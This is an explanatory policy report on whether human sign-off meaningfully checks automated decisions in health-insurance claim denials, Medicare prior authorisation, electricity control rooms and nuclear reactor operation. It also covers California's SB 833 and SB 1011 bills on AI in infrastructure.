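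Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that it never denies care, since the patient has already had the test. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their case, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. Even by that account, the doctor reviews the claim but not the patient's medical history.

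Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023 over its use of algorithms to deny health claims. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed. The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors use the system. Drozd held that the plan's wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the tests at issue. He has not ruled on whether their allegations are true.

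By August 2026, only two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent all affected patients, with briefing to run until March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

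### Forecasts of nursing-home stays

naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company, uses software called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit, families of patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal programme for older people, allege that UnitedHealth used these forecasts in place of doctors' judgment to end coverage while patients were still receiving care. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

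The surviving claims again rest on the insurer's own promise. UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). In March the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw the software, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care. These records could show whether UnitedHealth penalized reviewers for disagreeing with a forecast. The company does not have to disclose the source code or the data. In September the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

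The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests the software may have contributed, but naviHealth may also have brought in new staff and stricter policies, which could have raised denials without the software.

A doctor can quickly check a denial based on a code mismatch if the coverage list is sound. A denial based on a forecast of recovery is harder to check, because the doctor needs to know how this patient differs from the patients in the data behind the forecast. An appeal may also be decided too late to help. Patrick and Adamala (2025) note in *Establishing a National Framework for AI-Influenced Health Insurance Coverage Decisions* that appeals can take 15 to 30 days or longer, while rehabilitation usually lasts from days to several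 weeks.

### California's SB 1120 and other state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity and reserves those decisions for a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved. California already required a licensed reviewer, and plaintiffs suing Cigna accuse it of breaking that older rule. SB 1120 added conditions on the software and on what the reviewer considers.

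The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history "as applicable" and the patient's individual circumstances. The software may not rely solely on group data, and regulators may inspect the software. The insurer must decide within five business days of receiving the information it needs, or within 72 hours if waiting would seriously threaten the patient's health. The insurer has 30 days to decide on care already given.

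A denial sent to the treating doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. This rule may discourage bulk denials, because a medical director who denied 60,000 claims in a month would get 3,000 calls if one doctor in 20 phoned.

Nebraska's LB 77, passed in June 2025, requires a physician or other qualified professional to make the final review before an insurer rejects a claim, according to *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025), a survey by the law firm Cooley. Nearly two dozen other states introduced similar bills that year, and those in Minnesota and Connecticut would have banned AI from prior authorisation altogether.

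Medicaid is the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and MACPAC is the commission that advises Congress on it. MACPAC's report *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) compares the laws that seven states had passed by December 2025. Six of them (Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas) require human review of every denial. The seventh, Indiana, makes insurers publish their approval and denial statistics.

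The laws in California, Illinois and Texas cover simple rule-based programs as well as AI, while those in Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska cover only AI. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A system that looks up codes in a list could fall outside Nebraska's AI provisions, but California's law covers any "software tool" used for this purpose.

State laws also don't protect many people with employer insurance, because a federal law called ERISA governs their plans. Patrick and Adamala want Congress to amend ERISA to require independent audits, disclosure of the software's role and a named clinician for every denial.

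### WISeR, Medicare's pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS assigns each state a company that uses AI and clinical staff to review selected services CMS considers prone to waste or fraud. A doctor may ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

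CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to review a request and confirm that it fails Medicare's criteria before the company refuses it on medical grounds. The company should usually decide within three days, or two if delay could endanger the patient. A doctor whose request is refused may resubmit it as often as they like and may ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise.

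For each eligible refusal, CMS pays the company 25% of the average Medicare spending on that service in the area, before adjustments for earlier savings and for quality. If the average is $4,000, the fee starts at $1,000. CMS does not pay if the company reverses its decision on a resubmission within 120 days or the doctor wins an appeal, and it can take back fees already paid.

This gives the company a reason to avoid refusals that doctors will challenge successfully. But if it wrongly refuses 100 such requests and doctors get 60 of the refusals overturned, it still earns $40,000 from the other 40. The reviewer's incentive to avoid wrongful refusals is therefore weakest where doctors give up easily.

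Doctors with a good record can be exempted from review. The company must exempt those who submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have 90% or more approved, and it may set a lower threshold. Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026), a notice from one of the companies, sets it at 80%. The exemption lasts at least a year, during which the company may request records for no more than ten claims. This sample is so small that if a tenth of an exempt doctor's claims were unjustified, ten randomly chosen records would include none of them about 35% of the time.

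There is little evidence on results. A report from Sen. Cantwell's office, *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, uses hospital association data from 16 hospitals in Washington State and finds longer waits for patients. Cantwell opposes the programme, and the hospitals have an interest in ending it. In June Rep. DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS how many requests companies had approved, refused and dismissed, and what the appeal rate was. Without those figures, nobody outside the programme can tell whether its clinicians stop many wrong refusals.

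### What Medicaid's advisers recommended

Federal rules for Medicaid's private plans require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make each denial. MACPAC found that this wording implies that a human decides but does not expressly bar software from doing so. The part of Medicaid that states run directly has no equivalent rule. In May 2026, MACPAC's commissioners voted to recommend that CMS close both gaps and that states make plans disclose how they use automation.

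Requiring a licensed doctor to review denials would probably change little. The states and plans that MACPAC interviewed said their software only approves requests or refers them to a clinician, though one state let it deny requests for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete form. The Congressional Budget Office expects the proposed review requirements to have no effect on direct federal Medicaid spending, which is consistent with a rule that mostly confirms current practice.

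MACPAC also acknowledges that human review may fail if reviewers are not thorough or if the software presents a case in a way that favours its own recommendation. MACPAC's recommendations would require plans to disclose more about their testing and oversight, but would not set a standard for human review.

### What the rules require of the review

The table compares California's law, WISeR and the rules for Medicaid's private plans.

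| | Who must review a denial | What the reviewer must consider | Longest time allowed | What happens after a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 1120) | Licensed physician or competent licensed professional | Treating doctor's recommendation, clinical history, individual circumstances | 5 business days, or 72 hours if urgent | No penalty specified |
| WISeR | The company's clinician | Submitted records, against Medicare's criteria | 3 days, or 2 if urgent | Company loses its fee |
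| Medicaid private plans | Person with appropriate expertise | Patient's own needs, under MACPAC's proposal | 7 days | States report plans' appeals and denials |

California, Nebraska and WISeR set no minimum review time and no cap on the share of denials that may later be overturned. California comes closest to setting a minimum for the records a reviewer must consider, although the phrase "as applicable" leaves insurers room to argue that some claims need little history. Only WISeR attaches a direct cost to each overturned denial. According to Cooley, Nebraska's law requires a qualified reviewer. MACPAC adds that Nebraska insurers must publicly disclose their use of AI and open it to audit on request, but it lists no minimum for the review in any state.

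The deadlines all limit how long a decision may take, which pushes insurers to work faster. A rule could also require a doctor to spend several minutes on each case without delaying the patient much, but insurers could meet it by leaving files open on a screen. Time per case works better as a warning sign, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds cannot have read a patient's history, though one who spends ten minutes may still simply agree with the software. The German radiologists took a median of 16 seconds over mammograms that software had tagged as normal, with the image already in front of them. Insurers can also log which records the doctor opened, which is harder to fake.

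### The argument from speed

Insurers argue that automation mainly helps patients by approving requests faster. MACPAC cites industry reports of a median approval time of 29 seconds in some cases. One plan told the commission that it may struggle to meet the new deadlines without better automation. Software that clears simple requests also leaves reviewers more time for complicated ones.

This is a good argument for automatic approval, which California's law and MACPAC's proposals do not prohibit, but a much weaker one for automatic denial. ProPublica's documents also show that Cigna used PxDx to start refusing tests that it had been paying for automatically. In 2014 it estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it then added the test. This could not have made approvals faster, because Cigna was already paying for the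 test automatically.

Cost is a better defence of quick denials. Denying the nerve test saved about $135 per claim, while a conventional denial, in which a nurse and a doctor look at the file, can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars. If the law enforced a real review of each claim, insurers would probably pay many small claims they now refuse. Patients would avoid unexpected bills, but premiums would have to cover some unnecessary tests. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed PxDx, says it has saved billions of dollars.

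### How many denials are wrong

Neither MACPAC nor the researchers it cites found a study comparing denial rates, or wrongful denial rates, with and without automation. The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, where federal rules already require a person with medical expertise to make each denial. Patrick and Adamala report that insurers made 49.8 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023 and denied 6.4% of them, or about 3.2 million. In an earlier federal audit, 13% of the sampled denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate still held in 2023, insurers issued more than 400,000 wrong denials despite the required review.

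In some periods, insurers overturned about three quarters of the denials that patients or doctors appealed, a much higher rate than the audit's 13%. That rate exaggerates how many denials are wrong, because people are more likely to appeal strong cases and often send new evidence. The number of successful appeals understates how many are wrong, because so few people appeal. Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of PxDx denials. At the May meeting, MACPAC commissioner Dennis Heaphy said of Medicaid, "It's so rare that people appeal," according to Healthcare Dive.

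An audit like the federal one avoids this problem because it also covers patients who never complained. A regulator who had independent doctors reread 250 randomly chosen denials could estimate an error rate of about 13% to within roughly four percentage points. To find the catch rate, the auditors would also need the cases that software flagged and the medical director then approved. According to MACPAC, the outside organisations that already review Medicaid plans each year do not have to assess whether denials were clinically appropriate.

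## Electricity control rooms and nuclear reactors

Grid operators have far less time to check a recommendation than an insurer's medical director does, and one mistake can cut off power to millions of people. The United States has about 140 transmission control centres, counting backups. They take in new data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). Software already makes the fastest decisions in these rooms without anyone's approval. Developers now want AI to advise on the slower decisions, which certified operators make.

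### Who may change the grid

NERC's certification standard covers three control-room roles. A reliability coordinator oversees a whole region and has the final say on keeping it stable. A balancing authority matches generation to demand, and a transmission operator runs the lines and keeps their voltage steady. NERC requires reliability coordinators to be competent in eight areas, including power exchanges with neighbours, while transmission operators need five of these and balancing authorities four.

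Candidates for NERC certification take a three-hour multiple-choice exam on reliability standards and the basic principles of power systems, according to HSI's *Everything You Need to Know About the NERC Certification Exam*, a training company's guide. The certificate lasts three years. An exam like this can show whether someone knows what to do about an overloaded line, but it shows less reliably whether they would notice that a plausible recommendation relies on an outdated line rating. Companies prove compliance with work schedules and lists of desks, operators and certificates, so an auditor can check who was on duty but not how good their decisions were.

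Under NERC's definition, given in a 2015 FERC rule, an operating instruction is a command by the people running the grid in real time to change or preserve the state or output of a piece of equipment. A discussion of options does not count. By that definition, a software recommendation is not an operating instruction until an operator issues it as a command.

NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* governs how operators give these commands by voice in an emergency. The recipient repeats the instruction, and the sender confirms or corrects it. This catches a misheard breaker number but not a bad plan, much as the barcode scanner at UCSF confirmed a wrong dose of the correct drug.

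Neither standard requires a person to approve each action software takes. NERC's rule on supervising uncertified staff refers to "personnel", and its definition of an instruction assumes that a person gives one. A company that let software open breakers by itself would still need a certified operator at the desk, but it is unclear what that operator would have to do. Some proposed approval laws would address this gap.

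### Which actions wait for a person

A short circuit on a high-voltage line can wreck equipment before an operator could read a warning. Protective relays, which measure current and voltage, therefore open the breakers automatically, typically in about a tenth of a second. Automatic generation control compares generation with demand and sends small adjustments to power plants every few seconds.

| Action | Usual time available | Who or what decides | Sign-off |
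|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty line | Fractions of a second | Protective relay | No |
| Small changes in plant output | Seconds | Automatic generation control | No |
| Rerouting power by changing which plants run | Minutes | Certified operator | Yes |
| Switching lines in or out | Minutes | Certified operator | Yes |
| Shedding load | Minutes | Certified operator | Yes |
| Planning tomorrow's outages | Hours | Operators and planners | Yes |

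In a sense, people still approve the fast actions, because engineers choose the relay settings in advance, as clinicians choose the settings on an insulin pump. Shedding load means deliberately disconnecting some customers to protect the rest. Relays do this too if the grid's frequency falls too far, because by then nobody has time to decide.

Operators find load shedding the hardest decision on the list to get right. It harms people immediately and for certain, while the wider blackout it is meant to prevent might never have happened. Operators might therefore wrongly reject a recommendation to shed load, which could do far more damage than an unnecessary change to a prescription.

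NERC's *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017), a voluntary guideline, divides an operator's awareness into three levels: perceiving the state of the grid, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Software that recommends an action has in effect done all three. An operator who starts from the recommendation may skip the first two and judge only whether the projection sounds reasonable.

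### One recommendation for an overloaded line

Suppose it is 4 p.m. on a hot day, and transmission line A carries 920 megawatts (MW) against a limit of 1,000. The figures are invented, but a recommendation could go through these steps:

1. Forecasting software predicts that air conditioning will push the flow on line A to 1,060 MW by 5 p.m.
2. The AI system looks for a remedy and proposes opening a breaker on a smaller line that feeds power into A, so that some of the power takes other routes.
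3. A simulation calculates the result. The flow on A would be 940 MW at 5 p.m., while a parallel line, B, would carry 770 MW instead of 700, below its limit of 900. The program then removes each remaining line in turn. In the worst case, A would carry 1,150 MW, which is less than the 1,200 it can bear for a short time.
4. The operator accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. If the operator accepts it, they open the breaker from the console or instruct someone else to do so.

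The simulation is a strong check on the AI's reasoning, since a proposal that defies physics would fail it. But it uses the same data as the AI. Suppose a crew phoned in damage on B that morning and an engineer cut its limit to 750 MW, but nobody updated the computer model. The switching would overload B, but the simulation would still pass it, and only an operator who remembered the call would stop it.

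The operator could also relieve A without opening anything by cutting output at a plant that feeds it and raising output elsewhere, though the replacement power would probably cost more. A wrong override would waste some fuel, but a missed error could put a second line out of service, so a careful check is worth several minutes when the operator has an hour to spare. If another line had already failed and A were carrying 1,150 MW, the operator might have only 15 minutes to understand the problem, check the proposal and carry it out.

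### What eGridGPT leaves to the operator

eGridGPT is an AI assistant for control rooms from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government laboratory now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies. It combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid on which the software can test its proposals. Choi and colleagues regard human oversight as crucial, along with testing and validation, because a model may invent facts. They also want operators to be able to see the reasons for its advice.

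They say generative AI has the advantage of making utilities less dependent on AI experts and letting them concentrate on the AI's outputs. This may also be a weakness, because a utility without such experts would find it harder to learn how the model fails and would have to rely more on the operator at the desk.

eGridGPT's design follows a theory of how experienced people decide under pressure, which Kroposki applies to the control room in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. An operator sees alarms, recalls a similar case, tests a remedy with a study or simulation and then issues an instruction. eGridGPT is meant to help at every step before the instruction. But if the software supplies both the similar case and the simulation, the operator does little independent checking.

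Kroposki's slides also show a related tool that sorts alarms. In his example, an operator asks it to investigate a disturbance. It finds that lines are down at many substations and no measurements are arriving, and it offers to restart the data link. It then offers to rerun a calculation because lines are overloading, and to change the output of power plants because the frequency is falling. The operator can answer yes or no to each offer.

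Restarting a link or repeating a calculation is unlikely to do much harm, but changing plant output affects the grid immediately. If operators accept all three with the same keystroke, they may get into the habit of answering yes, as clinicians at UCSF did with dismissing warnings. A better design would make the offer to change plant output look different and show which measurements were missing when the software made it, since in this example the missing data could undermine the advice.

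The case for such tools is still strong. Kroposki gives a rate of 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, which is too fast for any operator to read and think about each one. He also says automated outage studies can simulate 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes, far more than a person could set up by hand. An operator who rejected all such help would miss more problems than one who used it carefully.

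In Kroposki's view, operators need help most in emergencies, when they also have the least time to check advice. For the same reason, the FDA does not trust doctors to review urgent recommendations independently. Kroposki envisions a future control room with both better recommendations for operators and more automation, "especially in emergency condition". If developers follow that plan, human approval may disappear first from the decisions where an error would do the most harm. That could still be the right choice if the software proves better than a hurried operator, but developers would need to show this with tests on emergencies, because good results in normal conditions are weak evidence of how the software would perform in an emergency.

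### How far control rooms use AI in 2026

NERC issued a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024, but it is only advisory, and companies can be penalised only for breaking NERC's reliability standards. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes decision support that could give operators recommendations at critical moments. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is more cautious. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, found enormous potential in its trials but expects that it "will not be fully realized overnight".

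Most AI uses that utilities have made public have little to do with controlling the grid. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator gave electricity, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Examples include predicting outages, inspecting trees near power lines with drones and helping customers. The regulator's definition of AI covers recommendations as well as decisions, so the lists should include any tool that advises control room staff. The regulator is concerned that AI systems can invent facts and fail in unfamiliar conditions.

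The federal government's Genesis Mission is paying for AI tools to support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

EPRI, a research institute that works with electricity companies, has started an initiative called SAFERai.power to test such tools before utilities rely on them. T&D World reports that the initiative plans an open-source toolkit for assessing risk, templates for documenting evidence and a framework that covers failure modes, guardrails and levels of autonomy. The levels of autonomy could matter most for sign-off, because they could set out which uses need approval and which may run without it. The more than 25 founding members include NERC, PJM, several large utilities, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The technology companies have an interest in easy tests, but outsiders will be able to inspect the toolkit. Utilities can ignore the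 results unless a regulator adopts them.

No published simulator study appears to have given certified grid operators wrong automated advice and counted how often they caught it. Researchers could repeat the intensive care experiment with grid operators on the simulators that control rooms already use for training, and include some errors that operators could catch only by making a phone call or checking a weather report. With 20 operators and five wrong recommendations each, they could estimate the catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points, or slightly less precisely because the same operator's answers tend to be similar.

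### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), which ran the official inquiry, concluded that the blackout "could have been prevented". Certified operators were on duty at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the blackout began, but they did not know what was happening.

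The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed at about 2:14 p.m. The grid stayed within its limits for another 51 minutes. At 3:05 p.m. a 345-kilovolt line touched a tree and went out of service, according to a timeline by BTW Media, and more lines failed over the next hour until nobody could stop the collapse. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) found that operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect that the software had failed. By then the first line had been out for nearly 40 minutes.

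The operators had the authority to act. FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, according to the inquiry findings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. But with no alarms, the operators did not know that three high-voltage lines were down, so they "took no action", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

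In this case the software gave no advice, which is a different failure from an operator accepting bad advice. When an alarm system fails silently, operators see no alarms, just as they would if the grid were healthy. An AI assistant that relied on alarms from the same software would have had nothing to recommend, so the operator would have had nothing to approve or reject. Sign-off therefore protects the grid only against problems the software detects, unless operators also monitor the grid themselves.

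The case also supports more automation. A simple program that checked whether alarms were still arriving could have warned FirstEnergy within minutes, while the grid was healthy and there was time to fix the fault. NERC blamed the operators for not noticing that the alarms had stopped, but people are bad at noticing when something stops. In a 2017 guideline, NERC tells operators at every kind of desk to monitor whether their alarm tools are working.

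The Midwest's grid operator, MISO, was meant to watch the wider region from its own control room, but it also failed to detect the emerging problem. FirstEnergy's staff didn't know their alarms were down, so they couldn't warn MISO or neighbouring operators, and no specific procedure required them to report the failure. BTW Media warns against blaming one piece of software, since poor planning, maintenance and coordination also contributed. That is fair, although working alarms would have given the operators a chance to make up for the other failures.

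The inquiry's first recommendation was to make the reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. Congress did so in 2005, and a company that now leaves a real-time desk without a certified operator commits a violation that NERC classes as severe. That rule would not have been enough to prevent the 2003 blackout, because certified operators were on duty at the time.

### Who may operate a reactor

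US nuclear plants reserve more decisions for people. Long-standing Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules allow only operators the agency has individually licensed, or trainees under their direction, to handle the controls that change a reactor's power. Protection systems can still shut the reactor down automatically, so automation may act alone to make the plant safer but not to raise its power.

The same regulation, § 50.54, also forbids load following, in which a plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). A gas plant can adjust its output every few seconds under automatic generation control, but at a reactor a licensed operator has to make the change.

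In March 2026 the NRC announced Part 53, a new set of rules that developers of advanced reactors can use instead of the older ones. Part 53 permits load following if the plant takes appropriate precautions. Plants can also propose their own staffing levels and justify them with analysis. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* notes that the rule also contemplates remote operation.

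Part 53 also creates a new kind of operator for plants that can limit the consequences of an accident without human action. Perkins Coie, a law firm, says that "generally licensed" operators replace individually licensed ones at these plants. A general licence covers everyone who meets its conditions, so the NRC does not have to license each person. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce the need for licences tied to a particular site.

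If the employer trains and examines its own operators, their position becomes more like a bank officer's. They may find it harder to stop a profitable plant because of a doubtful reading than operators licensed directly by the regulator would.

### Small reactors that may run by themselves

In May 2026 the NRC proposed further rules, known as Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similar risks. An executive order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rules. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) describes reactors that produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts and could serve remote communities, military bases and disaster areas. A village with a small reactor could struggle to pay for a full crew of licensed operators, or to persuade them to move there.

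The proposal would let developers design reactors for off-site or autonomous operation, according to the NRC's outline. One licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet, according to the trade magazine POWER. The NRC (2026) would keep separate licensing rules for "operator-dependent facilities" and let other plants use generally licensed operators, who would have their own requirements for training, examinations and proficiency.

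Utah justifies reducing doctors' review of prescriptions with evidence that the software rarely makes mistakes. The NRC justifies relaxing its rules mainly by the reactor's design, because many microreactors would use gravity and natural convection to cool themselves if something went wrong. In the earlier formula for the value of review, Utah is trying to show that the error rate, e, is low, while the NRC wants proof that the harm from an uncaught error, H, is small. The NRC's approach is safer where the proof is sound, because it does not depend on testing the software against every possible situation. But it works only for machines whose worst accident engineers can calculate in advance, which excludes transmission grids.

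The risk is harder to calculate when one person oversees several reactors, because their faults may not be independent. Suppose an operator oversees 20 reactors, and each has five faults a year that need an hour's attention. If the faults are independent, only about 1 in 100 will begin while the operator is dealing with another. But if a faulty software update reaches all 20 reactors at once, the operator has to deal with 20 faults in the same hour. The reactors' passive cooling should still prevent a serious accident, but all their customers could lose power at the same time. A regulator could limit this risk by requiring companies to install updates on a few reactors first.

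The NRC still treats the question as open. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) notes that the agency asked the public specific questions about remote and autonomous operation. No commercial microreactor was running anywhere when the draft came out, according to SEJ's *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules For New Era Of Reactors*, so there is no operating record of how quickly a remote operator would notice a fault at one.

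## Bills and laws on human approval of AI in infrastructure

NERC's rules require a certified operator in the control room but do not require that operator to approve what software does. Two California bills would have required human approval, but neither became law. Montana passed a law on AI in infrastructure in 2025, after removing from the bill a requirement that people be able to take back control. The European Union requires that people be able to intervene in some AI systems.

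An approval rule makes an action wait until somebody agrees to it, whereas a power to intervene lets somebody stop an action that would otherwise go ahead. If the person on duty is distracted, an approval rule blocks good and bad actions alike, while a power to intervene lets them all through.

### What SB 833 would have required

California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025 as a statement of intent to legislate. By July it was a detailed bill, and *California SB 833*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, gives the full text. The bill covered state agencies that use AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. By 1 July 2026, each agency would have needed a procedure in which a human monitored the AI in real time and approved "any plan or action" before it was carried out.

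California's SB 833 would have covered critical infrastructure including energy, dams, water, transport, health care and financial services, but not private companies. It would have applied to the Department of Water Resources, which runs dams and hydroelectric plants, but not to the private utilities that supply most of the state's electricity. The staff analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) cites CAISO, the state's main grid operator, as an example of AI use in energy. CAISO is a nonprofit corporation, so the bill might not have covered it either.

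SB 833 would have required agencies to identify their own covered systems, and the committee's staff had reason to doubt that agencies would do this well. When the Department of Technology asked agencies about "high-risk" automated decision systems, 198 replied and none reported using one. The survey used a different definition from SB 833, but the staff still found the result hard to reconcile with the state's growing use of AI.

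Under SB 833, the approver could have been any human, licensed or not. Each agency would have had to designate at least one employee to administer the procedure and take yearly training in AI safety and risk management, but the approver did not have to be that employee. Agencies would probably have used their existing operators as approvers, though the bill did not require it.

The trained employee would also have assessed each system every year, covering the agency's compliance, the AI's performance, any changes the procedure needed, and risks such as mass casualties or more than $500,000 in property damage. A summary would have gone to the Department of Technology. The agency would therefore have assessed itself, and the bill did not require it to measure how many wrong proposals its approvers caught. The July text also set no penalty for breaking the rules.

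### The "substantially disruptive" exception

The oversight staff could have lifted the approval requirement if they decided that prior review was "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system". The agency would then have reviewed the system's actions periodically. The bill did not specify how often, or what share to check. A human would still have monitored the system in real time, but the bill did not require that person to be able to stop it.

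The exception was easy to use because it depended on whether approval would disrupt the AI system, rather than whether it would endanger the public. Any software designed to act every few seconds would qualify, however much damage it could do. The exception also seems to apply to a whole system at once. If one program adjusted a dam's gates every minute and planned next week's water releases, the agency could have stopped approving both, even though a person would have days to check the plan.

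CalMatters' *SB 833* records an earlier version of the bill with a narrower exemption. It covered only existing systems, and only if human oversight would cause an immediate pause that would destabilise them. But it exempted those systems from both monitoring and approval, with no later review. The July version exempted more systems from prior approval but kept some supervision of them.

### Why SB 833 stalled

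The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0, and the Assembly's privacy committee passed it by 15 to 0. The main opponents were technology and business groups led by TechNet, an industry association. In the arguments the committee quotes, they objected to a duty to report AI incidents, which they said could expose trade secrets and left companies unsure when they had to report. The committee quotes no argument from them about human approval. McNerney agreed to remove the reporting duty, and the committee's staff thought this met the opponents' main concern.

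Cost then became an obstacle for the bill. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) estimates that the Department of Technology would need $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year afterwards. The Office of Emergency Services expected to spend $4.6 million and then $2.6 million a year, mainly on six new staff. The total across all agencies might have reached tens of millions of dollars a year. The state's fire agency said it already used human oversight for its AI tools but could not say what that cost.

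The Assembly Appropriations Committee made SB 833 a "two-year bill" on 29 August 2025, which postponed the decision to 2026 (*Preliminary Results*, 2025). Its final decision was "Hold in committee" (*Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026*, 2026). The committee gave no reason either time. Cost is the most likely explanation, since the committee's job is to weigh spending. At the 2026 hearing it also passed McNerney's bill on automated decisions about workers, so it did not oppose AI rules in general. The *Legislative Update* from CSAC, the association of California's counties, describes the bills held that week as "effectively dead". The session ended on 31 August.

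Oakland Privacy, a group that supported the bill, argued that one serious incident would cost far more than the oversight. With invented figures for illustration, a bill costing $30 million a year would pay for itself if it prevented one $3 billion disaster in a century. The argument depends on approvers preventing such incidents, but neither committee had evidence on how often they stop a dangerous proposal.

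### SB 1011 and the licensed engineer

After SB 833, McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 1011 (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). The bill covered electric and gas utilities, including private ones, but its approval rules applied only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that propose switching, change control-room settings or alter the records engineers rely on.

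According to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026), the original bill would have required a person to approve every output of a high-risk system and banned such systems from acting on their own. A licensed engineer would have had to approve any output that amounted to an engineering decision. Before using a system, a utility would have had to file a safety plan with its regulator and run the system in a staging mode for 18 months, unless the regulator set a different period, with people auditing and approving every change.

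The staging mode could have produced the evidence on error rates that SB 833 lacked. If an AI system made 20 proposals a day, a utility would collect nearly 11,000 in 18 months. If independent checks found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors would probably be below 0.03%. But few of those proposals would concern emergencies, so the rate in emergencies would be less certain.

The bill described in CalMatters' *SB 1011* (2026) would have required a utility to report, within 24 hours, any outage affecting more than 500 customers if its high-risk system had contributed, and to explain the root cause within 30 days. It would have given unions 180 days' notice of any automated system that significantly changed their members' work. Labour unions sponsored the bill, which would also have restricted layoffs.

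The bill defined automated systems so broadly that it threatened equipment utilities already used. An automatic recloser, for example, cuts power when it detects a fault and restores it if the fault clears. The committee's staff warned that requiring human approval for every output could stop utilities from using reclosers and the automatic valves that shut off gas after an earthquake. The California Municipal Utilities Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, called the bill "a de-facto ban" on automated decision systems. It had a strong case on reclosers, since waiting for a person to approve a power cut could let a fault start a wildfire.

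In April McNerney replaced these rules with an instruction to the state's Public Utilities Commission to write standards by 2028. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) lists four conditions the standards had to set for reviewers:

- They have expertise in the part of the utility that the AI affects.
- They have enough information, time and access to data to evaluate its output.
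- They can reject or change the output without suffering for it.
- No performance target or workflow makes rejection impractical.

The earlier version of the bill covered whether approval would work more fully than any other text in this comparison. A reviewer with Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim and monthly scorecard would have failed at least the condition on time. The version of 18 May, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), dropped all four conditions and no longer required a licensed engineer. It instead required enough staff for "meaningful" review and left the commission to decide how many that was. The commission would also have set the approval rules for uses that were high-risk, safety-sensitive or likely to have a material effect on operations.

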